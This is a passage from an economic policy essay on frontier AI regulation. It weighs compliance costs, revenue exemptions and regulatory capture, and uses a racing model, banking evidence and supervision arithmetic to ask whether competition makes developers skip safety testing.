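This is a sound argument against applying the rules to everyone. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue and 100 percent for one with $20 million. The existing state laws mostly avoid the problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the level at which the same cost would be 4 percent.

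The argument is weaker at the frontier because training already costs so much. In the earlier model of market entry, the number of firms plus one is proportional to 1/√F, where F is the fixed cost. If compliance raises F by 1 percent, that number falls by only about half a percent. A long wait could cost far more than the audits, but the developer with the best internal model would lose the most from it.

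Exemptions create a safety problem. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and customise. A revenue threshold exempts start-ups even if their models are dangerous. Legislators could base the threshold on measured capability instead, but small companies would then have to pay for some testing to find out whether the rules apply to them.

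Amodei answers the charge by arguing that voluntary promises fail if even one developer breaks them: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Anthropic can also point to burdens it has accepted without any law, such as the delay to its next model, but neither point proves that its motives are pure.

A bill's details are better evidence of capture than anyone's motives. It would be odd to ask a captured legislature for rules on internal use, evaluators whom the developer cannot choose or an exemption for small firms. A high threshold for government action, evaluators paid by the developer and the removal of state laws are easier to explain as favours to the industry. The leaked draft had more of these last three provisions than the November essay did, so Anthropic's critics had better evidence of capture in October than Sacks had in November.

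### Safety against competition

Competition can make developers less careful. In a hypothetical case, two more months of testing would lower the chance of a disaster from 2 to 1 percent. A disaster would cost the developer $40 billion, so the testing is worth $400 million to it. Releasing before its rivals is worth $1 billion, and each rival has a 30 percent chance of releasing during those two months. With one rival, testing costs the developer $300 million on average, so it does the testing. With two rivals, the chance that at least one releases first is 51 percent, so testing costs $510 million on average and the developer skips it.

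If the disaster would cost everyone else $1 trillion, the testing is worth over $10 billion to society in either case. More competition has lowered prices but made the risk much larger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of developers racing to build a powerful AI. In the model, adding developers could increase the danger, especially when taking risks mattered more than skill. The danger also grew when developers knew more about each other's progress. This is an argument for giving sensitive facts about capability to a regulator or auditor instead of publishing them, even though publishing them would help customers and investors more.

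Evidence from banking points in the same direction. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) found that American banks with more market power, which had more future profit to lose, held more capital and appeared less likely to fail. Government-backed deposits also made risk-taking cheaper for banks, so the effect may be weaker for AI developers.

Fewer developers are also easier to supervise. If each developer independently has a 95 percent chance of obeying a rule, the chance that all of them obey is 86 percent with three developers but only 60 percent with ten. That difference matters a great deal when a single careless company could cause the harm.

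On the other hand, a regulator facing a single developer has no rival model to check its claims against and no alternative supplier if it withdraws its services. The developer could charge more, and officials might hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals and banks depend on. A mistake in that model would also affect all its users at once.

A binding rule could remove much of the conflict. If all three developers in the example had to test for two months, none could overtake the others by skipping the test, so society could have both the testing and the competition. This works only if the rule covers every developer that could win the race. Chinese developers are only months behind, and an American law can't make them wait. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with strict export controls on chips, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation. These measures would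 protect the American lead but also weaken the foreign open-weight models that now help keep prices down.

Advocates of light regulation, such as Sacks, worry most about rules that entrench today's leading AI companies. Their case is strong if frontier markets stay open and existing law can deal with visible harm, but it is much weaker for harm that nobody can see or undo.

Supporters of stronger competition policy distrust agreements between developers more than they distrust competition. They can accept government safety rules that apply to all companies, but not a private agreement among developers on who gets the best models and when. This position works best if regulators can set those rules. But while Congress fails to act, blocking voluntary agreements may leave nothing in their place.

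Those who want strict safety rules accept slower progress and perhaps fewer developers to avoid a catastrophe. How much of this sacrifice is reasonable depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which is what outsiders find hardest to judge from what developers now disclose. Mandatory incident reports, independent audits and public testing therefore have some value on all three views, because they would help to establish whether stronger measures are necessary. The three groups disagree much more about access duties, joint delays and blocking powers.
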